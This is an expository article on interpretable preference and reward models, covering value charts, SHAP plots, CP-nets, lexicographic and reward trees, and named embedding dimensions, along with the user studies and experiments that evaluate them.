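The tenant's answer settles the top row, which compares flats B and A, because B is the flat the tenant chose plus a balcony. The next row follows from independence, since a balcony on both sides cancels out. The third row stays open because the tenant may mind a rise from €1,000 to €1,200 much more than one from €800 to €1,000. If the software allowed only straight lines, this row would change from "some" to "all", because a €200 difference would be worth 25 minutes at any rent. The chart would look more certain even though the tenant had given no new information.

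A display can therefore show how much the person's answers have settled. A ranked list could print necessary preferences in black and open ones in grey, and each curve could become a band between the lowest and highest heights that fit the answers. Siskos's traveller would see a bar for the weight of price running from 5% to 94%, which accurately shows what five ranked options establish. The display would have to warn that values at the ends of different bars can't always hold at once, since price and time can't both have a weight of 90%. The open pairs are also good candidates for the next question. Further answers can add necessary preferences and remove possible ones, but can't do the reverse.

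The diagram can also show how confident the person is in their judgements. In an example from Greco and colleagues, a chief executive hiring a sales manager is sure how he ranks four candidates he has interviewed and less sure about a fifth he hasn't met. Bold arrows mark the preferences that follow from his firm judgements, and dashed arrows mark those that also depend on his less certain judgement about the fifth candidate.

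These results are called "necessary", but they hold only if the answers are right and the additive form is appropriate. A careless choice shifts the weights of a Bradley–Terry model a little, but here it excludes every utility function that disagrees with it. The method can tolerate a limited total error, but someone has to set the limit.

Some sets of answers fit no additive function. For example, the tenant might prefer the cheap, distant flat when neither flat has a balcony, but the expensive, close one when both do. The balcony cancels out in any additive function, so no such function fits both answers. The software can find the smallest sets of answers whose removal would restore a fit, and present them to the tenant as alternatives. It can't determine whether the tenant made a mistake or values a short commute more when the flat has a balcony.

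Greco and colleagues consider it an advantage that people don't have to interpret or even see the curves, because most people struggle to work out how a curve's shape affects the ranking. They may be right, but a tenant who sees only that flat B beats flat A can't tell that the model values a balcony at €100. Listing the necessary preferences alongside the bands would let tenants check both the conclusions and the trade-offs behind them.

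### Dragging weights and dragging rows

An interactive chart lets the person see what a weight does by changing it. *ValueCharts* (Carenini and Lloyd, 2004) presents a table with a row for each option and a column for each feature. A column's width shows the feature's weight, and the filled part of a cell shows the option's score on that feature. In the paper's house-hunting example, being right on a park has a weight of 0.42 and being in the best neighbourhood has a weight of 0.28, so the neighbourhood column is two-thirds as wide. Stacked bars show each option's total score. When the user widens a column by dragging its edge, the other columns adjust and the totals change at once.

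Carenini and Lloyd had not yet tested the design on users, but Bautista and Carenini (2008) later did in *An Empirical Evaluation of Interactive Visualizations for Preferential Choice*, where 20 students used it to compare hotels. The students answered questions such as which three hotels scored highest and what would happen if one weight rose and another fell by the same amount. They got 97.4% of the tasks right, which is good evidence that people can learn to read the chart in under an hour. However, the experimenter had just walked them through building the model, and a model they helped build is easier to understand than one that software has inferred. The study also didn't compare the chart with any other tool.

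Half the students used a version that kept the value curves on screen, and half used a version that showed them on request. The group with the curves always visible did better on eight of the nine tasks. If the versions were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the same ten people did all nine tasks, so a group that was slightly quicker to begin with would do better on most of them with either version, and the group with the curves always visible was also younger. The differences in time on individual tasks were not statistically significant. The result is therefore a weak reason to keep the curves visible where there is room.

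Other tools use the same idea. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) added lines that connect each item's positions in two rankings, so users can see which items rise or fall when the features are combined differently. A qualitative study of the tool found that people could solve complex ranking tasks quickly. *How Applicable are Attribute-Based Approaches for Human-Centered Ranking Creation?* (Barth, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) describes RankASco, in which users shape the scoring function for each feature themselves. The paper compares RankASco with a general-purpose tool in a study with 24 participants.

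All of these tools rely on people knowing how much each feature matters to them. Wall, Das and colleagues observe in *Podium* that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why. Their software infers the weights after the user drags rows of a table into the order they like and presses a button. For every pair of rows the user has moved or marked, it subtracts one row's features from the other's. It then uses a method called Ranking SVM to look for weights that give the preferred row in each pair the higher score. The weights appear as bars, which the user can also drag.

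The software always returns a set of weights, even when no weights could produce the user's order. A column therefore shows where the user put each row and where the model ranks it, so the user can see which of their preferences the model doesn't match. Users are less likely to notice that if they mark fewer than five rows, the software adds neighbouring rows and treats the current order of those rows as intended. A tenant who drags one flat up the list would then also be giving opinions on flats whose listings they may not have read.

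Wall and colleagues tested Podium with four experts in information visualisation, who used it to rank films. All four found it useful for thinking about their own preferences. When the model kept returning one film to the top, a participant compared the experience to "having an argument with the model". Another concluded from the weights that she had a subconscious preference for newer films.

She may have been right, but the session didn't test this on further choices. Two of the other participants ranked films they hadn't seen lower. For someone who has mostly seen recent films, that habit alone would produce a weight on newness. When the model didn't match their own views, one participant doubted it, while two looked through the data for reasons its weights might make sense. People who can persuade themselves that a weight makes sense are not reliable judges of whether it is correct, though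 four experts are too few to show how common this is.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

People often want to know why the model gave a particular option its score. SHAP, a widely used technique for explaining predictions, divides the difference between that score and the average score among the features. For an additive function, each feature's share is the feature's score for that option minus the feature's average score. Suppose the flats on the tenant's list have an average rent of €1,000 and an average commute of 30 minutes, and half have balconies. Flat B then scores 2 points above average, with 0 from rent, 1.5 from the commute and 0.5 from the balcony.

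A bar chart shows each share as a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot starts at the average and begins each bar where the previous one ended, so the last bar ends at the prediction. A force plot places all the bars end to end on one line, with the positive ones on one side and the negative ones on the other.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared the three charts in two experiments with 267 and 279 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants looked at predicted prices for two houses in Boston, based on 12 features such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. Each person saw two of the three charts, one for each house, and answered nine questions about each chart. Two questions asked which features mattered most, four asked about the direction of their effects,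 and three required adding effects together.

The waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart on the first house, even on the questions about adding up, which its design should suit. It had a small advantage on the second house, after people had practised. The force plot did worse, mainly when people saw it first. The researchers had expected both of these more elaborate charts to help. Using a statistical model, they estimate that a typical participant would get about 87% of the simplest questions right with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. For the second experiment, they turned the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive effects to the right, but neither change clearly helped. Skill with charts made no clear difference, and people who knew more about AI did slightly worse. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts.

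The same model estimates that, even with bar charts, a typical participant scores a little below 50% on the harder questions, which are about direction and adding up. Some of this is due to the wording of the questions. For example, one asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a certain value, and many participants chose a set that was large enough but not the smallest.

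The most revealing question was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was that the chart doesn't show this, but 91% of participants said the price would go up or down. Flat B shows why they were wrong to infer this from the chart. Its commute has a bar of +1.5 only because 15 minutes is shorter than average, and a longer commute would lower its score. A tenant who took the bar to mean "you like commuting" might correct a weight that was already right. The commute curve shows immediately how a longer commute would change the score, which is a good reason to put it next to the bar.

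The experiments covered a single prediction task, Boston house prices, and none of the charts showed uncertainty, so they don't show how people would read the bands described above. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many people answered the question about increases from common sense about house prices instead of from the chart. People have much stronger beliefs about themselves than about house prices. Those beliefs could help a tenant notice that a bar is wrong, but they could also lead the tenant to see what they expected. The quiz can't distinguish these possibilities because it tested only whether people could read the chart, not whether they thought the model was right.

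## How can preferences that depend on one another be drawn?

An additive chart gives a balcony the same value in every flat, but some preferences depend on other features. Suppose a balcony adds 3 points on a quiet street, where the tenant likes to sit outside, but subtracts 1 point on a noisy street, because the balcony door lets in traffic noise. Without a balcony, a quiet street is worth 2 points more than a noisy one.

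| | Tenant's utility | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, balcony | 5 | 4 |
| Quiet street, no balcony | 2 | 3 |
| Noisy street, no balcony | 0 | −1 |
| Noisy street, balcony | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the closest least-squares fit an additive function can achieve when all four kinds of flat are equally common. It adds 4 points for a quiet street and 1 for a balcony, which is the average of the balcony's +3 on a quiet street and −1 on a noisy one. The balcony weight therefore has the wrong sign for noisy flats and is a third of the right size for quiet ones. It also depends on which flats are listed. If three-quarters of them were on quiet streets, with balconies equally common on both kinds of street, the balcony weight for the same tenant would be +2.

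The tenant can't fix this by editing the number. Any positive weight is wrong for noisy streets and any negative weight is wrong for quiet ones, so the profile needs a different form.

### Grouping the features that interact

The smallest change is to keep the sum but let one term cover several features. This is generalised additive independence, or GAI:

u = u₁(rent) + u₂(commute) + u₃(balcony, street)

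To use a generalized additive independence (GAI) model, a person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to each combination of features within every group (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012, *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*). A GAI network draws each group as a node and links the groups that share a feature. On the tenant's chart, the rent and commute panels stay the same, and the single balcony bar becomes one bar for each combination of balcony and street.

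The tenant can still read prices from the model. At €100 a point, a balcony is worth €300 a month on a quiet street and minus €100 on a noisy one. Once the numbers are filled in, the model also determines how any two flats compare.

The numbers become harder to interpret when groups overlap. Suppose a parking space adds 1 point on a quiet street and 2 on a noisy one, so the street now belongs to two groups. The software could subtract 6 points from both quiet rows of the balcony table and add 6 to both quiet rows of the parking table. No flat's total would change, but the balcony table would look very different.

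| | Balcony table | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, balcony | 5 | −1 |
| Quiet street, no balcony | 2 | −4 |
| Noisy street, no balcony | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy street, balcony | −1 | −1 |

A tenant who read the right-hand column would think the model had learned that they avoid quiet streets. Braziunas and Boutilier say utility can "flow" between groups through a shared feature, so one group's numbers mean nothing on their own. Potential shaping can similarly change a reward function's numbers without changing which behavior is best. The differences between rows with the same street stay the same, so the balcony is still worth +3 or −1, depending on the street.

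The designer can remove the ambiguity by picking a default flat, say one on a noisy street with no balcony and no parking. The balcony table then shows the utility of flats that differ from the default only in that table's features, and the parking table shows only what parking adds. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) likewise proposes a standard form in which every parameter has a sound interpretation.

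The same convention keeps the questions short. The software can fill in the balcony table by asking about flats without parking, with no mention of rent or commuting. It might ask the tenant to choose between a quiet flat with no balcony and a gamble between the best and worst rows of the table. This tenant would be indifferent at even odds, because the flat's value of 2 is halfway between −1 and 5. The software still has to ask some questions about whole flats to put the groups on a common scale. Braziunas and Boutilier tried the method on a problem with 26 variables and found it fast enough for interactive use.

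Someone also has to decide which features interact. Once the groups are set, the numbers can be fitted to a person's choices much as they are for an additive function, with each table row treated as one more feature. But 30 features form 435 possible pairs, and a single group of ten yes-or-no features needs a table with 1,024 rows. GAI therefore suits people whose preferences involve a few interactions, each among a few features.

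### Arrows instead of numbers

Many tenants would find it easier to say "on a noisy street I'd rather not have a balcony" than to supply any of these numbers. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) build a model called a conditional preference network entirely from such statements. Each statement holds only when all else is equal. They quote a philosopher who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one, but meant only tables of similar height, wood and price.

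A CP-net has a node for each feature and an arrow wherever the preference about one feature depends on another. The tenant's net has an arrow from street to balcony, and each node has a small table.

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Street | none | quiet over noisy |
| Balcony | quiet street | balcony over no balcony |
| Balcony | noisy street | no balcony over balcony |
| Rent | none | lower over higher |

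The sign error of the additive fit can't arise here, because the two balcony preferences have separate rows. The street and balcony rows are also enough to rank all four combinations in the tenant's true order. To prove that the tenant prefers one flat to another, the software looks for a chain of single changes, each an improvement according to one of the tables. For example, it can get from a noisy flat with a balcony to a quiet flat with a balcony by removing the balcony, moving to a quiet street and putting the balcony back. The tenant can check each step separately.

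A CP-net does not record how strong a preference is, so it leaves most trade-offs undecided. No chain connects a noisy flat at €800 with a quiet one at €1,100, because the quiet flat is better on one feature and worse on another. Flats A and B are incomparable for the same reason. The net also omits interactions that change only the strength of a preference. Parking is worth twice as much to the tenant on a noisy street, but the net has no arrow from street to parking because the tenant wants parking on quiet streets too.

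Drawing an arrow from the street to the balcony also means that, all else equal, violating the street preference is worse than violating the balcony preference. This doesn't fit a tenant who claims not to care about the street in itself but wants a balcony only if the street is quiet. They would prefer a quiet flat with a balcony to a quiet one without, rate that equal to a noisy flat without a balcony, prefer that to a noisy flat with one, and rate that equal to the quiet flat with a balcony. These preferences form a loop, so no ranking can satisfy them all. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two features into one or drawing arrows in both directions, though a net with such cycles isn't always consistent.

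The software can easily find the best option by working down the arrows and giving each feature its preferred value, given the choices already made. This takes time proportional to the number of features. If the tenant has to live on a noisy street, the software picks a flat with no balcony. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to arrange medical records on screen. A doctor states how to display each item depending on the others, and the layout adapts when a reader opens a scan.

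Comparing two given options can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for nets without loops, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Software can quickly sort flats into an order that doesn't contradict the net. But the tenant's statements won't support the order of some of the flats, and a plain ranked list wouldn't show this.

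### Learning the arrows

Learning a CP-net from choices can take a lot of data. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) calculates the VC dimension of these nets, a measure of how flexible a class of models is and so how many examples it takes to learn one. For n yes-or-no features with no limit on the number of arrows, the VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 for ten features. If each feature depends on at most one other, the paper proves a lower bound of 19 for ten features.

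Efficient methods exist for learning these preferences from choices between two options that differ in a single feature, as long as each feature depends on only a few others. If the options can differ in two features, even checking whether a given net fits the answers can be NP-hard. A tenant's rental history will contain few pairs of flats that differ only in the balcony, so the software would have to ask about such pairs. Alanazi and colleagues provide a nearly optimal way to choose these questions when each feature depends on at most one other, and a variant that tolerates some wrong or missing answers.

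Alanazi and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Koriche and Zanuttini, in which the software can show the person its whole net and ask for a counterexample. When the software can ask for both counterexamples and single comparisons, the number of questions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They argue that single comparisons alone can't achieve this. This is a mathematical argument for letting people inspect the model, but it assumes that they will always find an error if there is one.

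### Putting the most important feature first

A lexicographic preference tree ranks the features, which settles the trade-offs that a CP-net leaves open. The most important feature is at the root, and if two flats differ on it, the tenant prefers the one that is better on that feature, whatever their other features. If the flats match on it, they are compared on the next feature along their branch, which can differ between branches. The tenant's tree might start with the street. On the quiet branch, having a balcony could come next and then the rent, while on the noisy branch the rent could come next and then not having a balcony.

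The tenant can follow this tree like a set of instructions, and a complete tree settles every comparison. It does this by ruling out compensation, so no saving on rent can make up for a noisy street. The table compares the forms on three pairs of flats with equal commutes.

| Pair | Tenant's utility and GAI | Additive fit | CP-net | Lexicographic tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, €800, no balcony, or the same with a balcony | no balcony | balcony | no balcony | no balcony |
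| Noisy, €800, no balcony, or quiet, €1,100, no balcony | noisy | quiet | undecided | quiet |
| Noisy, €800, no balcony, or quiet, €1,200, balcony | quiet | quiet | undecided | quiet |

In the middle row, the tree ranks the pair incorrectly, while the CP-net does not rank it at all. An agent that signs leases would do better to ask the tenant about this pair than to follow the tree.

If a person's choices follow such a tree, the software can easily find one that fits. It picks any feature on which the choices never conflict, puts it at the root, sets aside the choices that this feature settles, and repeats the process in each branch. Real choices usually contain contradictions, so the software has to look for the tree with the fewest errors, which this procedure is not guaranteed to find.

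*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (Allen, Moussa and Liu, 2019) proposes a framework that learns a model, such as a lexicographic tree, from a person's choices and draws it for them. The person gives feedback, and the framework revises the model until the person wants to stop. The paper describes a design for a tool and doesn't establish that people understand the trees or that their feedback improves the models.

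### From comparisons to a reward tree

A tree can also include numbers. In a reward tree, each branching point tests one feature against a threshold and each leaf holds a reward. The tenant's street and balcony preferences fit in a tree with three tests and the values 5, 2, 0 and −1 at its leaves. Smooth effects are more awkward to draw, because a tree approximates a straight line for rent with a series of steps, and each additional step requires another test.

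Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, developed these trees for agents that act step by step. A person watches pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish, and judges which is better. From these judgements, a standard ranking model gives each trajectory an overall score. The software then divides each score evenly among the trajectory's time steps, and a leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall within it:

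leaf reward = Σ (score per step × steps in the leaf) / Σ (steps in the leaf)

Suppose three simulated flights of 20 steps have scores of 60, 40 and 20, or 3, 2 and 1 per step. The leaf for flying below a certain altitude contains no steps from the best flight, two from the middle one and eight from the worst. Its reward is (2 × 2 + 8 × 1)/10 = 1.2, while the leaf for all the other steps has a reward of 2.16. The tree therefore gives low flying a lower reward, though the person never mentioned altitude.

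Dividing the score evenly is crude, since the person may have based their judgement on one moment. But Bewley and Lecue found it more stable than their first approach, which was to fit the leaf values by least squares. That gave extreme rewards to leaves that an unusually good or bad trajectory had visited for as little as one step.

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage the software tries splitting each leaf at every threshold of every feature, and makes the split that leaves the scores within each leaf as similar as possible. After reaching a size limit, it undoes the splits one by one until a single leaf remains. It then keeps the size that had the lowest total of prediction error and a fixed penalty per leaf. A designer who wants a smaller tree can raise the penalty.

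Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with about 600 comparisons each, roughly an hour of human time. When a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, the resulting agents did as well in two tasks as an agent trained directly on that reward, and slightly worse in the other two. Agents trained on comparisons pooled from 62 people learned to balance a pendulum and land a spacecraft nearly as well as before, but they failed to reach the food in a maze or to drive a car reliably to its goal.

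The tree showed what had gone wrong with the car. Its first splits sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but lower splits penalised leaving a narrow horizontal band and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful drives people saw went straight ahead, so the method credited the straight driving as well as the arrival. This is the same problem as with the balconies that were always on the top floor. A reader who knows the task can see at once that the car shouldn't be rewarded for facing away from its goal.

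In another experiment, one person compared trajectories while the agent was still learning. When the comparisons stopped early, the tree's rules were too loose. One rewarded the spacecraft for being near the ground, whatever its speed, and the spacecraft crashed. When the same number of comparisons was spread over more of the training, the tree penalised fast descents and the spacecraft landed softly.

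### How reward trees compare with neural networks

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) compared reward trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks for a fast jet. The jet had to fly in formation with another aircraft, chase one that was moving erratically, or approach a runway. Each model learned from 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, which were described by 30 features such as altitude and roll.

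They also changed how the tree grows, choosing the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted instead of the one that makes the scores within each leaf most similar. They scored the trained agents on the true reward. The table shows medians of ten runs, where 0 means that an agent did as well as one trained on the true reward and 1 means that it did no better than random.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splits | Tree, old splits |
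|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

So with the better trees, agents fell short of ideal flying by about 4 to 12% of the gap between ideal and random flying. The negative figure means the network's agents slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to optimise.

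The difference in size is far larger. Each tree had about 20 leaves and takes roughly 60 numbers to write down, including the feature chosen at each test. The network had three layers of 256 units, or about 140,000 weights.

The trees did worst on formation flying, where the true reward is a simple weighted sum, possibly because a tree's output changes in steps and so approximates such a sum poorly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees fall less far behind networks as the true reward becomes more complicated, but three tasks are too few to establish this. On formation flying and landing, the new trees predicted which way the comparisons went better than the networks did, but still produced worse flying. A model's accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well an agent acting on that model will behave.

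A reader can see what a tree has got right and wrong, as with one 17-leaf tree for the chase task. The true reward has a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree included that threshold. Agents trained on the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The true reward also favours staying 20 units from the other jet, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it couldn't distinguish a good distance from a dangerously short one. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, based on a single time step from one good flight.

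Bewley and colleagues could also trace a rule back to the answers behind it, which can't be done with a network's weights. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 time steps from four flights. The data included 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the low flight lost all of them. Someone who disputed the rule could look at those comparisons and decide whether altitude had really been the reason.

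The aircraft study involved no pilots; formulas supplied all the preferences, without errors in the main experiments. When random errors were added, performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong. That is encouraging, but random errors are milder than the systematic ones people make. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, described plans for tests with real human preferences, and the 2023 study still leaves them to future work. The evidence that the trees are readable comes from their designers, who knew the true reward while reading them.

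### Trees for images

The aircraft trees rely on features that engineers chose in advance. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, also trained trees on raw images. Each branching point computes a probability of going left, so gradient descent can train the whole tree as it would a neural network. The reward is either an average over all the leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each, or the value of the most likely leaf, and only the second gives a reader a short path to follow.

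The simplest test involved a cart balancing a pole. The preferences required the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on a stretch of track, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart went too far. A tree with four leaves visibly relied on the pole's angle and had no clear rule about the cart's position. Agents trained on it still earned a perfect 200 points from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the track, they earned about 8, against 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network had the same fault, and agents trained on it scored about 21, but the fault was discovered only after an agent had trained on the network and failed.

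Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. They already knew about the bias in the data, so they knew what to look for in the tree. Their result on the Atari game Beam Rider is more persuasive because it revealed an error they had not expected. The tree rewarded moments when the player was about to hit an enemy ship, but not the yellow flash that marks a hit. The same flash appears when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently learned to associate it with that. Agents trained on these rewards hid at the edge of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a network did the same, but its designers had no way to predict this.

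Larger problems reduced both readability and performance. In a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, where higher digits earned more, agents using the averaged reward reached 97.3% of the best possible return, against 97.7% with a neural network. Following only the most likely leaf lowered that to 92.9%. Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how this four-level tree sorted the digits. On Beam Rider, the average of the middle half of scores was 95 for the best tree and 255 for the network. On Breakout, another Atari game, it was 29 for the best tree and 49 for the network. In both games the best tree used the averaged reward, so the agent learned from a reward that a reader can't trace to a few decisions.

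*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Bewley and Lecue's trees among the readable reward functions, along with an approach whose main limitation is that it assumes a weighted sum. But a tree is only as readable as the features it tests. A pilot can understand "altitude below 50", but a test on thousands of pixels needs a picture to explain it, and a chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent of altitude. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) therefore starts with named concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness, and predicts preferences from those. People have to label examples of each concept. Doing this for every pair of answers would be too much work, so the method requests only the labels it estimates will be most informative.

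## How can a model stored as thousands of numbers be given named dimensions?

Charts, CP-nets and reward trees all start from named features, which are often missing. If the tenant chooses between written listings, for example, the data has no column for noise or daylight. The software usually passes each listing through a neural network that returns an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text. Wojtowicz and colleagues use an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each option, so a preference model fitted directly to these embeddings has 4,096 weights.

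The tenant can't interpret those weights, because no single number in the embedding has a meaning the tenant would recognize. The network spreads a quality such as quietness across many numbers, and each number contributes to many qualities. But a direction in the embedding can have a recognizable meaning. It is a list of 4,096 coefficients, and an option's position along it is the sum of the option's numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient. If quiet flats score high and noisy flats score low, the direction measures quietness, and labelling it "quietness" makes it a named dimension.

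Fitting a smaller model doesn't supply the names. Some personalised reward models learn a few directions shared by everybody and give each person one weight per direction, which might leave eight numbers to read instead of thousands. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows why labelling those directions one by one can be meaningless. Suppose the software has learned directions a and b, and the tenant's utility is 2a + b. It could equally have learned p = a + b and q = a − b, with utility 1.5p + 0.5q. If a measured quietness, neither p nor q would measure it alone. Yet every flat gets the same score either way, so no choice the tenant makes could favour one pair over the other, and the names have to come from somewhere other than those choices.

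### From reasons to directions

Wojtowicz and colleagues get the names from a language model, which they ask why people might choose one option over another. Their method, weights to words, needs only a collection of options to start with. It has five stages:

1. The software samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, so that the reasons will cover subtle contrasts as well as obvious ones.
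2. The language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each side. The prompt asks for short, general tastes, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", and forbids any mention of the two options by name.
3. The language model merges these reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into a small set of dimensions. Each dimension has a name, a description of its low and high ends, and a sketch of the sort of person who prefers each end.
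4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options and judges which has more of the quality. It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed, and the software discards verdicts that change. A Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into a score for each option.
5. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, finds the direction in the embedding that best reproduces those scores.

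The whole process takes about four hours on four data-centre GPUs. Scoring, the step that links each name to the embedding, takes most of that time.

The ten dimensions used in the film experiments included emotional depth, action intensity and humour intensity. *Meet the Spartans* illustrates the low end of emotional depth and *The Color Purple* the high end. To check the regression, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each direction with a cruder one, the average embedding of the high-scoring options minus that of the low-scoring ones. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.56 to 0.83 across films and moral dilemmas. This agreement is reassuring about the regression, but both directions depend on the same language model's judgments.

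### Ten weights and a sentence

The software then describes each choice only by how far the two options differ along the named dimensions, and ignores the rest of the embedding. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this domain projection. The difference in utility becomes

u(A) − u(B) = θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + … + θ₁₀d₁₀

where dₖ is the difference between the options on dimension k and θₖ is the person's weight for that dimension. Suppose film A is 1.2 higher than film B on humour and 0.8 lower on action, and the films match on everything else. Someone with weights of 1 for humour and 0.5 for action gets a difference of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which gives film A a 69% chance. Ten weights are far easier to pin down than 4,096, and a coincidence such as alphabetical order can't take the credit for a choice unless some dimension happens to track it.

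The names also let the software describe its inferences in words. After each choice, it finds the three dimensions on which the options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range, and places each difference on a five-step scale. For films, the steps are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love", so a person who has just chosen a quiet drama might read "You aren't into action intensity". Each statement is based on that choice alone.

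Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two ways of editing these statements. In affirm/remove, the person keeps or deletes each one. In category select, they can move it to any of the five steps. The software averages the answers for each dimension across every time it came up.

Suppose the steps are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that four of a person's choices each lead to a statement about humour, with suggested values of 2, 1, −1 and 2. Someone who loves comedies, but once chose a drama for its lead actor, would remove the statement worth −1. A removed statement counts as 0, so the average is 1.25. With category select, they could set all four to "love" and get an average of 2. Under affirm/remove, the score is therefore 0 both for someone who is indifferent to humour and for someone who deletes "You aren't into humor intensity" because the opposite is true.

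After scaling these averages to the same overall size as the weights fitted to the choices alone, the software finds the weights that minimise

choice penalty + (λ/2) Σ θₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (θₖ − θ̄ₖ)²

The choice penalty is the Bradley–Terry penalty from the flat example. The term with λ keeps the weights small. The term with μ pulls each weight towards θ̄ₖ, the value from the person's edits, so μ sets how much the edits count relative to the choices. With no choices, each weight would settle at μθ̄ₖ/(λ + μ). The live version of the moral-dilemma study used λ = 0.01 and μ = 2, which gives 99.5% of the edited value.

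In this estimator, a dimension that never came up has θ̄ₖ = 0, so the μ term pulls the dimension's weight towards zero, as if the person were indifferent to it, even though they never said so. Each statement also comes from a choice that the penalty already includes, so confirming the statement risks counting the same evidence twice.

### Testing the named dimensions on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas by choosing which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices after five practice questions.

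A third of the participants in each study only made choices. For them, the researchers compared the named dimensions with ten random directions in the same embedding. The other participants also edited statements, so for them the researchers compared the named dimensions with and without the edits. The researchers measured accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it from the rest.

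| Group | Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | named against random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm/remove | edits against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Category select | edits against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures are percentage points of held-out accuracy, and all of them except the −0.7 are statistically significant.

Ten random directions are a weak baseline because they will miss most of what distinguishes one film from another. A fairer baseline is principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options' embeddings vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. So among models with ten dimensions, requiring readable ones did not noticeably reduce predictive accuracy.

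The evidence that the edits help is weaker. The gains in the table come from values of λ and μ that the researchers chose after the experiment, using cross-validation so that no participant's results influenced the values used for that participant. With the values used during the sessions, affirm/remove gained 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films, and category select gained 1.1 and 0.5. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. The named dimensions kept most of their advantage, at 7.3 and 4.6 points. Anyone using the method in a new domain would need a pilot to set μ, and Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest about 50 people.

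In both studies, the model with edits was well ahead after a few choices, but the model without them caught up as choices accumulated. Edits would therefore be more useful in a system that gets a new user every day than in one with years of records.

People preferred the edited profiles whether or not the edits made predictions more accurate. Participants compared profiles from the model with and without edits side by side, and rated their preference on a six-point scale. On dilemmas, they leaned towards the edited profile by an average of 0.47 points for affirm/remove and 0.64 for category select. On films, the averages were 1.07 and 1.37, even though affirm/remove did not improve accuracy there. Participants also rated the edited model's predictions higher, by between 0.43 and 0.81 points.

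Recognition may explain part of this, since participants had just told the software what they wanted it to write. The choices-only group's ratings are better evidence that the method's predictions appeal to people, because that group had no edits to recognise. Its members still rated predictions from the named dimensions above predictions from random dimensions, by 1.46 points on dilemmas and 2.17 on films.

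Wojtowicz and colleagues tested models based on 20 choices by simulating people who cared about only two or three of the ten named dimensions, so the names covered everything that mattered to these people. Without edits, the models correctly predicted only 56 to 65% of left-out choices. Some errors were unavoidable because the simulated people chose with some randomness. But a real person's reasons may also fall outside the ten names, so people should expect a profile based on 20 choices to contain mistakes.

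### What the ten names leave out

The named dimensions account for a small part of how the options differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues took random pairs of options and measured how much of the variation between their embeddings lay along these dimensions. The share was 15.1% for dilemmas and 14.6% for films. With 15 dimensions each, it was 17.2% for a set of wines and 6.2% for answers written by language models.

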